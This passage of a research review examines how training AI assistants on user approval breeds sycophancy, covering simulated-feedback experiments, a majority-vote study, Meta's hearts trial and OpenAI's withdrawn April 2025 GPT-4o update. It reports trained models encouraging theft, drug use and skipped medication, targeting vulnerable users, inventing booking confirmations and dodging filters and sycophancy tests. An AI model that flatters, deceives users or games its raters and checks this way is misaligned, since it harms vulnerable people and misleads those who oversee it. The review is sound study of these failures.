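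Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 people had used AI for mental health or counselling. Of these, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision on the AI's advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey can't show how many would have done the same without it.

### What a thumbs-up measures, and when agreement is reasonable

A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to an answer soon after reading it. That reaction partly reflects things that matter in advice, such as whether the assistant understood the problem, explained itself clearly and was kind. People with no personal stake value these qualities too. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI answers with the top-voted Reddit advice on the same questions and ranked the AI answers higher overall, as well as on effectiveness and warmth. So users who like an assistant's advice may simply be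 recognising that it is better than what they would get elsewhere.

But the user rates the answer before she knows how her decision will turn out. Asking her again a few weeks later would help, though people tend to defend decisions they have already made.

Users can have good reasons to want support. Someone who has spent a year deciding to leave may need practical help and some encouragement, and an assistant that reopens the question would be a nuisance. Lee makes a similar point about comfort, arguing that a chatbot that starts by contradicting someone on a terrible day may be accurate but cruel, and that one that always disagrees is as useless as one that always agrees. Sharma and colleagues accept that for users in acute crisis, immediate safety should come before helping them work out their own values.

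The higher ratings for flagged conversations may partly reflect a liking for direct answers, which many people reasonably prefer. In the preference-model test, if a user asked Claude to make a moral judgment for her, a direct reply counted as risky, while turning the question back to her did not. The model that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to two answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". By that standard, "I'd talk to him before deciding anything" could count as riskier than a page of questions, though advice to talk to him first can be as direct as advice to leave him. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

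This defence works best when people know what they are getting. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many participants described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that participants who talked to the critical chatbot used such words about as often. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also swayed more by its agreement. A user who wanted an impartial opinion and mistook a comforting reply for one has been misled, unlike a user who wanted comfort and recognised it. Both may press thumbs-up, and a reward model trained on those ratings cannot directly distinguish them.

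## Experiments that train models on simulated approval

People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, but this doesn't prove that training on those ratings changes an assistant's advice. A direct test requires training a model over several rounds, with new ratings each time. Doing this with real people would be slow and expensive, and unethical if the advice became dangerous, so researchers have mostly used AI models to simulate the raters.

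### Repeated training on simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the assistant talked to thousands of users simulated by an AI model, which scored its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

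The researchers trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. KTO needs only a good-or-bad label on a single answer, which a thumbs-up button provides, while some other methods need comparisons between answers. The updated model then talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. A simpler method, which trained only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but worked more slowly and less reliably.

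The experiment covered four settings, with about 130,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: users struggle with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence | Support for the harmful behaviour | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Political questions: users hint at liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
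| Action advice: users are unsure whether to try something risky | Advice that led them to try it, because they then enjoyed it | Play down the risks |
| Booking: users want a ticket or a table, but the booking system always fails | Apparent success, since users couldn't see the error | Invent a confirmation, or talk them out of booking |

Before training, the model behaved well in nearly every case, apart from some action-advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets wanted to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called her plan "clever" and told her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice. In an action-advice conversation, it said "trust your gut" to an organ-transplant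 patient who was thinking of skipping a dose.

This is some evidence that a shift can accumulate, because the simulated users judged the newest model's answers in every round. But each round was one small training step, and a company may take thousands of steps for a single release. The growth over a few rounds may therefore resemble change within one update more than drift across several years of updates. The growth also levelled off once the model had found the answers its raters liked best.

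### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

In the first runs, every therapy user rewarded encouragement, which Williams and colleagues considered unrealistic. They then split the users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, still gave high ratings to encouragement. The others, described as independent, preferred answers that were kind but honest.

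Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. The researchers illustrate this with two versions of a chef called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, who send the same message. Mateo has yelled at a junior cook and snapped at his wife, and wants to control his anger. The model offers to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but tells the gullible one that his staff and family are weak and that his wife "needs to be more submissive".

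This model could read the profiles, so it could earn high ratings from both groups, whereas a 2% minority on a forum would be outvoted. The covariance result described earlier applies to each group separately, and among vulnerable users bad advice scored higher. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of such users matters more than their share. Two per cent of 3,200 conversations is 64, but two per cent of a million is 20,000, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

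The model's advice shifted differently for different users rather than toward one extreme for everybody. If the model gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user and to nobody else, only 2% of its answers would be harmful, and a count of all answers could easily miss the change. The political setting shows mirroring most clearly, because the model told both socialists and conservatives that they were right. Action advice came closer to directional drift, because the model pushed undecided users toward the risky choice. Since the model and the training method were the same in both settings, the difference must come from the users and what they rewarded.

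The Mateo result depends on a profile that describes him as gullible. An online critic objected that the researchers had practically told the model whom to target. Carroll, replying as micahcarroll, called the design a poor choice but argued that it probably made harmful behaviour harder to learn, since a safety-trained model should be more careful with a gullible person. Follow-up experiments partly support him. When the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target vulnerable users slightly faster than when profiles called them gullible.

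In another follow-up, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by how they replied. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. When the model can't reliably tell users apart, it also gives some harmful advice to people who never rewarded it.

However, half of the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, which makes weak clues much more useful. Suppose a clue identifies both kinds of user correctly 90% of the time. If half of all users are vulnerable, so are 90% of those the clue picks out. If only 2% are vulnerable, the figure falls to about 16%. Giving harmful advice to everyone picked out would then raise the average rating only if vulnerable users liked it more than five times as strongly as the others disliked it. So the experiments show that a model can target a small group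 it can easily recognise, but not that it can find one from weak clues. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) are slightly more cautious in the conference version, writing that training "can learn" to target the 2%, where the earlier version had "will learn".

Real assistants may have quite good clues, since some store notes about their users from earlier chats. If the woman with the forgotten birthday has complained about her boyfriend for months, the assistant doesn't need to guess from a single message which way she is leaning.

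### Why safety examples and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every training round. This helped slightly in some settings, but not much even when the examples made up 75% of the data. One likely reason is that the safety examples came from other conversations. They taught the model to behave well there, but the therapy users still rated harmful encouragement highly.

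The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations and trained the model to avoid them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best and none reliably eliminated it.

In therapy talk, the filter recognised harmful answers well, but the model still learned to give them. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from the mild cases that got through. If users rate "you deserve a drink now and then" above "try to cut down", and neither is bad enough for the filter to reject, training on that preference can push the model toward "have as many as you like", even though it never trained on such an answer.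 The same could happen with relationship advice. Even if a developer removed every answer as harsh as "leave tonight and block his number", the advice could keep getting harsher if users still preferred "this has to change" to "keep an eye on it".

In the booking setting, the filter was told to watch for hidden errors, and it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned another way to avoid admitting the failure. When a user wanted a pass for a film festival, it suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring and that she could watch a shorter film first. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024), a talk on these experiments, compares this to a game of whack-a-mole. A developer who removes one bad behaviour without changing what the ratings reward may get a subtler one in its place.

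### Why standard sycophancy tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran two existing sycophancy tests on the trained models. The first measures whether a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics depends on how the user feels about the work. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

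| Model | Quiz questions | Feedback on work |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Therapy talk, with safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The quiz test detected the changes in the therapy and political models when every user rewarded agreement. Carroll has admitted that the original paper was wrong to call these increases small. But the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as before training, and the action-advice model seemed to improve. The therapy model trained with safety examples got the best quiz score, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on these tests might have been more confident in releasing it than the original.

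The tests missed the change partly because they didn't include the user profiles that triggered it. Carroll expected that adding a vulnerable user's profile to each question would raise the scores a lot. The tests also measure agreement about facts and poems, but the action-advice model had learned to leave out risks and the booking model had learned to hide errors, and a model can do either without agreeing with the user. To find out whether an assistant's relationship advice had shifted, a developer would need to ask it about relationships and vary the user profile.

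Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. According to one user's profile, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, but the model concluded that they were wrong. Training had not included written reasoning, so the distortion came from rewarding the answers alone. The test's instructions were rather extreme, though, and pressed the model to examine repeatedly why it had each goal, so its ordinary reasoning might look different.

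### Training on a majority vote

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, each simulated user rated only their own conversation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a setup closer to a forum where readers vote on posts. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities voted for the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice.

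Like voters on r/relationship_advice, these readers judged messages that weren't answers to their own problems, and the winning message became the example to follow. Majority voting exaggerates a moderate preference, as in the earlier forum example, though less so with only 20 voters. But the readers voted independently, so the experiment left out the herding that Muchnik and colleagues found on a real site.

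In another version, El and Zou trained the model to predict the readers' comments as well as write the winning message. The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found various problems before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
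| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase in disinformation highlighted in the abstract is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. Some of the disinformation was fairly minor, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the figure in the article was "at least 78".

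The changes in campaign statements are the most relevant to advice. One candidate began as a "defender of our Constitution" and ended up opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The model had no information about individual voters, so it could only move toward what most of them liked. This fits the earlier prediction that onlookers' votes favour drift in one direction. However, the effect was modest, at two or three percentage points, and campaign statements are supposed to persuade people.

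Approval may not have caused all of these changes. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 50.5% of the time, so training had barely made them more popular, but misleading claims still increased. Perhaps training on any set of its own sales pitches would have made the model a little less careful. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have separated the effect of the votes from the effect of training itself.

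The researchers also tested one result with real people, who compared pairs of product descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So what the model learned from simulated shoppers also worked on real people, at least for sales. The researchers trained each model only once, so the experiment can't show whether the problems would keep growing over repeated rounds of training.

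### A reward model that barely raised sycophancy

Training on preferences doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) compared the assistant OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-LM, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning against a public reward model, Starling-RM. They asked both for comments on 100 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. Starling-LM adjusted its comments to the user's opinion only slightly more than OpenChat did. In a separate test on 200 poems, Starling-LM's comments were more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and only 7% of the time when the user disliked it. Starling-LM was clearly sycophantic, but most of its sycophancy was already present in OpenChat.

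Papadatos and Freedman also had OpenChat write up to 32 comments on each poem and kept the one that Starling-RM scored highest. The chosen comment became less sycophantic as the number of comments grew, whereas a reward model that favoured agreement would have made it more so. They call these experiments preliminary, and with 100 poems a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance, but this decline was clear.

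They suggest that Starling-RM learned only from preferences generated by AI, which may reward agreement less than people do. It may also have been too small to learn a preference for sycophancy, or a preference for truthful answers may have outweighed it. When they repeated the selection test on 300 poems with UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on both human and AI preferences, choosing from more comments increased sycophancy. The two reward models differ in several ways, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Still, the contrast matches the covariance result, in which the direction of the change depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. The contrast is better evidence against blaming preference training in general than against the concern about training on thumbs-ups, because Starling-RM never learned from users' ratings.

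### How closely the simulations resemble real training

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated vulnerable users to reward harmful encouragement. They therefore assumed that some people rate bad advice highly, and tested how training on those ratings affects a model. Real preferences are much weaker and noisier, as in the live chats studied by Cheng and colleagues. Williams and colleagues also scored every simulated conversation and trained only on the best and worst, whereas most real users give no feedback. A model would probably need far more real conversations to learn the same harmful advice, though a large company has far more of them.

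The researchers describe the action-advice setup as unrealistic because simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. For some choices, this is fairly plausible. A patient who skips a dose may feel fine that afternoon, and someone who breaks up with her boyfriend may feel relieved that evening, whether or not it was a good decision. The larger problem is that the simulation gave every user who took the risk a good experience. Some real users would come back upset, and their ratings would discourage the model from giving that advice.

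Most of the experiments used a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and conversations in which it gave only one or two replies. The same harmful behaviours emerged in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so they aren't specific to one model. Leading assistants are more capable than any of these. They might be less prone to giving harmful advice, but they might also be better at recognising who would welcome it. Training on conversations of up to ten turns became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen in much longer conversations, like the severe cases from Claude.

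Companies also train models on separate scores for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, whereas the simulated ratings were the only goal in the main runs by Williams and colleagues. Adding a score that penalised each harmful therapy answer by more than the simulated users rewarded it should have reversed the result. The filters were a cruder version of such a score, and their failures suggest that the score would need to penalise subtle harm as well as obvious harm. Han and colleagues still saw some gaming of the ratings in Meta's live trial, which kept its helpfulness and safety scores, but it consisted of overusing affectionate goodbyes.

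Evidence from real people is more limited. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This suggests a possible link, but those platforms offered AI companions, which differ from general assistants in users and purpose. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgments seemed to make models better at misleading people. Carroll has since linked to a follow-up he helped write, whose title is a question about whether that study's evidence is valid.

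## Two companies that trained on real users' reactions

The simulated users in the training experiments rewarded whatever the researchers had told them to, but Meta and OpenAI have each trained an assistant on real users' reactions and published an account of the results. Meta ran a randomized trial that varied only how much weight the reactions had. OpenAI released an update, withdrew it within days and then explained what it thought had gone wrong.

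### Meta's randomized trial

Han and colleagues first had to choose which reaction to train on. They checked whether people who left hearts, thumbs-ups or thumbs-downs on their first day were still using Meta's assistant 8 to 14 days later. When the share of messages a person hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they stayed were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The team chose hearts partly because of their link to continued use and partly because people tended to give them to encouraging answers.

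The reward model that the team trained to predict hearts was fairly accurate. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the hearted message higher about 85% of the time. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts, also closely tracked how much each version had changed the rate of hearts in live tests (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely heart a refusal.

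The team then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
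| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight (95% confidence interval of just under 1% to about 19%) and by 28% at the higher one (about 19% to 37%). The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

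Even the larger gain is only 280 more hearts per million messages. If hearts caused people to stay, and the link between hearts and staying held for such small changes, that gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that training on hearts made people much more likely to keep using the assistant.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher weight. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between helpfulness scores are meaningful. The scores fell by 0.07 at the lower weight and 0.25 at the higher weight. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would therefore prefer the original assistant's answer about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively.

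Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so the loss of helpfulness doesn't prove that users were rewarding unhelpful answers. They attribute the loss to a limited training budget, in which effort spent on hearts leaves less for other goals. An unrelated third goal might have lowered helpfulness just as much. Safety conflicted more with hearts, since answers that scored well on safety tended to score worse on hearts.

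### More cheerful answers and fewer questions

The most visible change was in tone. The assistant became what the team calls "positive and bubbly" and used more exclamation marks, but the length of its answers hardly changed. In one of the paper's examples, a user says their day is going badly. The original assistant and the version with the lower weight on hearts both offered to talk about it. The original ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the other ended by saying that tough times are temporary and offering a list of resources.

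Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did. Many of these questions were probably just polite, such as "How can I help you further?" But an assistant also needs to ask things like what the boyfriend said when he realised he had forgotten the birthday. If training on hearts discourages those questions too, the assistant will know less about the woman's situation when it advises her, whether it tells her to leave or to stay.

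In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often leave one when a conversation ends well. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye more often, even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. At the higher weight, it answered one user's repeated gibberish with a series of goodbyes.

The word "bye" itself can explain only a little of the 28% gain in hearts. At the higher weight it appeared in about 2% more of the messages, and if each of those got twice the usual number of hearts, the total would rise by about 2%. A wider habit of ending conversations could explain more. If people leave one heart when they finish chatting, and the assistant starts wrapping up after eight messages instead of ten, hearts per message would rise by 25% without anybody being happier. The trial measured hearts per message,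 so some of the gain may have come about this way.

Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. So training on hearts had some of its largest effects in conversations like the one about the forgotten birthday. But Han and colleagues didn't measure what the assistant advised. It may have earned more hearts by giving the same advice more warmly, or by starting to tell people what they hoped to hear.

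One of the high-scoring answers in the paper suggests that users don't reward only agreement. The answer, which seems to be written to someone involved in street crime, is affectionate but also encourages him to change his life and choose "a path of redemption". A single answer can't establish what the reward model scored highly in general. Asking all three versions the same relationship questions would have been a better test.

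The trial also covered only one round of training. Nobody collected hearts on the most cheerful version and used them to train another, so the results can't show whether the change would have kept growing.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations "toward productive outcomes". Users soon noticed a more obvious change. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

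Some other answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". In its later analysis, OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people toward impulsive actions.

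By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as it should. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt late that night, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes in this update, including the extra reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

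A team can be right to approve each of several changes on its own and still be wrong to combine them. If the main signal outweighs users' preference for agreement by a comfortable margin, each change might use up only part of that margin and pass its test. Together, the changes could use up the whole margin and change which signal dominates, much as halving the second reward did in the earlier example of competing signals.

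### Why the tests favoured the update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about that year's problems with ChatGPT. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on a small share of users. The clear winner was a version employees came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

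The last check before release was informal. Members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talk to each new model to judge how it feels. They thought HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and they set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss it. In OpenAI's own account, which differs a little, some testers felt the model was "slightly off", but their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

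OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A sycophancy score to weigh against the favourable user data might have given the testers a better chance of winning the argument.

Users preferred HH in testing but then complained loudly about it. Fortune quotes one plausible explanation, that flattering answers probably win when people compare two side by side, but people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. The first compliment is pleasant, but after the model has called twenty of your ideas brilliant, its compliments are worthless, and you may start to doubt its other judgments too. A thumbs-up can't capture this change because it records only how the person felt about one answer.

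The complaints may also have come from a different group of users. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer the flattering version, 38% slightly prefer the old one and 2% can't stand the new one. The flattering version wins the test 60 to 40. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2% is ten million people, enough to fill social media with complaints. If so, the test measured the average user's preference correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was treating that preference as enough reason to release the model.

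The two explanations lead to different predictions about ratings. If people tire of flattery, thumbs-ups should fall after a few weeks, and later training on those ratings would partly undo the change. If most people go on liking flattery, training on new ratings would keep reinforcing it. OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days, which was too soon to tell which explanation was right.

### A sudden change or several steps

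OpenAI restored the 27 March version, which employees called GG, and described it as "more balanced" than HH. But on 27 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the versions he meant. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than any earlier version. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026 carried by To Vima, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

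Users had noticed the change before HH existed. eWeek reported ahead of the April update that users were complaining, in Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes, that ChatGPT was relentlessly chipper and didn't push back on even their worst ideas. On 25 April, the day HH finished rolling out, Altman was already promising a fix to someone who found the model "very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable* also describes weeks of complaints.

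OpenAI gave GG to paying users first, and Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* reported that free users would get it over the following weeks. So complaints that built up through April could reflect one change gradually reaching more people rather than a model steadily getting worse. But GG and HH were separate updates, and HH considerably worsened a problem that users had already noticed in GG, so the model appears to have moved in the same direction twice.

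The start of these steps is harder to date. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace one of the first warnings to March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. They attribute the new behaviour to a series of updates that year. Some of the smaller changes OpenAI announced went in opposite directions. In January it said GPT-4o was using more emoji, and in March it said the model was using slightly fewer.

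OpenAI had also been training on users' preferences well before it added the thumbs signal. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted by Low, 2025, in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) describes a method that employees called LUPO, or "local user preference optimization". Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on this data were barely better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Engineers kept using the data in later updates, despite warnings from some colleagues that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

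It isn't certain that OpenAI was training on the thumbs data for the first time. The software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used it in this way before, after collecting it for years. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it used thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to teach its models in general. A few days later, it described them as an additional signal introduced by the April update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way, such as to choose training examples, and turned it into a separate score only in April.

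Two steps are consistent with gradual drift, but they don't show that a feedback loop caused it. OpenAI says it trains each update from a pre-trained base model, so GG's habits wouldn't pass automatically to HH. The training recipe may be a more likely way for them to carry over. OpenAI tests many small adjustments for each update and combines the ones that look good. If users like an adjustment that makes the model a little more agreeable, engineers have a reason to keep it in the next recipe and add another. Sycophancy could then grow from one update to the next even though each model is trained from a base model. OpenAI hasn't published its recipes, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

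### What each case can prove

Meta's three assistants differed only in the weight on hearts, and users were assigned to them at random, so the weight must have caused the brighter tone and the extra goodbyes. OpenAI changed several things at once and compared the result with an older model, so its comparison can't isolate the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company concluded that the problem was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's public account is more cautious and attributes the problem to several changes. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to train versions of HH that each left out one change and measure how sycophantic they were. It hasn't published any such test.

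The OpenAI case is more informative about how an assistant responds to what people ask. Validating doubts and urging impulsive actions go beyond tone, and either could change what someone does about a relationship. Both sound mostly like mirroring the user's mood. HH might have told someone furious about a forgotten birthday that she was right to leave, and told someone in a hopeful mood that her boyfriend clearly loved her. But the evidence is OpenAI's description and screenshots that users chose because they were striking. Neither company has published a count of how often its assistant recommended leaving a partner, before or after the change.

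Meta's result makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, because it shows that a fairly small weight on approval can noticeably change an assistant even when it is also trained on scores for helpfulness and safety. But it doesn't show that thumbs-ups caused the worst of HH's behaviour. People use hearts and thumbs-ups differently, and Meta's most heavily trained version gushed and said goodbye too often, which is much milder than congratulating someone for giving up their medication. The milder result may partly reflect what Meta looked for.

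### OpenAI's promised changes and its interest in return visits

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy to its standard tests, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle changes, along with any known limitations. These measures address what went wrong with HH, where the testers had doubts but no test results to support them.

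In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible aim, but satisfaction over months is hard to measure. OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

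This is partly right, since someone who gets bad advice and realises it may well stop using the assistant. But HH did well on return visits too, so giving those visits more weight would have made releasing it look even better. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were also more willing to return to a chatbot that agreed with them. Good advice can also make a person return less. The woman with the forgotten birthday has no reason to ask about her boyfriend again if they sort things out in one honest talk, but she may be back every evening if the assistant helps her stay angry at him for months.

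Commercial pressure to increase usage continued after the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In another memo in December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be on top in LM Arena. One person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that training on such signals had produced "a 'wow' bump" in daily users, more than just a significant rise.

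OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That is a reasonable way to use ratings, and Meta's trial suggests that giving user feedback a low weight does less damage than giving it a high one. But the right weight is hard to know in advance, and the people choosing it can see changes in the number of daily users long before they can see how the model has affected those users' lives.

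### Whether anyone would notice a slower change

Public complaints got HH corrected faster than any internal process did. They worked because the change was abrupt and easy to see. Suppose over-the-top praise appears in 10% of a model's answers. If one update raises this to 40%, a tester who reads ten answers from each version will typically find four gushing ones instead of one, and users will soon be posting screenshots. Ten updates that each add three percentage points would produce the same rise, but the tester is unlikely to notice any one of them by reading ten answers, so no single release looks like a mistake.

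GG's history supports this worry. It was sycophantic enough to annoy thousands of people on Reddit, but OpenAI left it in place until HH replaced it. When HH provoked a much bigger reaction, OpenAI returned to GG as the balanced alternative. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, and the release notes list no update to its personality in between. The public outcry therefore reversed the change to HH but left the earlier change to GG in place.

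Users would find a shift in relationship advice harder to notice than flattery. Anyone can recognise absurd praise in a single answer, but "you deserve better, and it may be time to leave" is an ordinary thing to say to someone whose boyfriend forgot her birthday. She can't see that an earlier version of the model would have suggested talking to him first, or that thousands of other people are getting the same reply. Even if the model's advice had changed a great deal, no single reply would look ridiculous enough to share as a screenshot.

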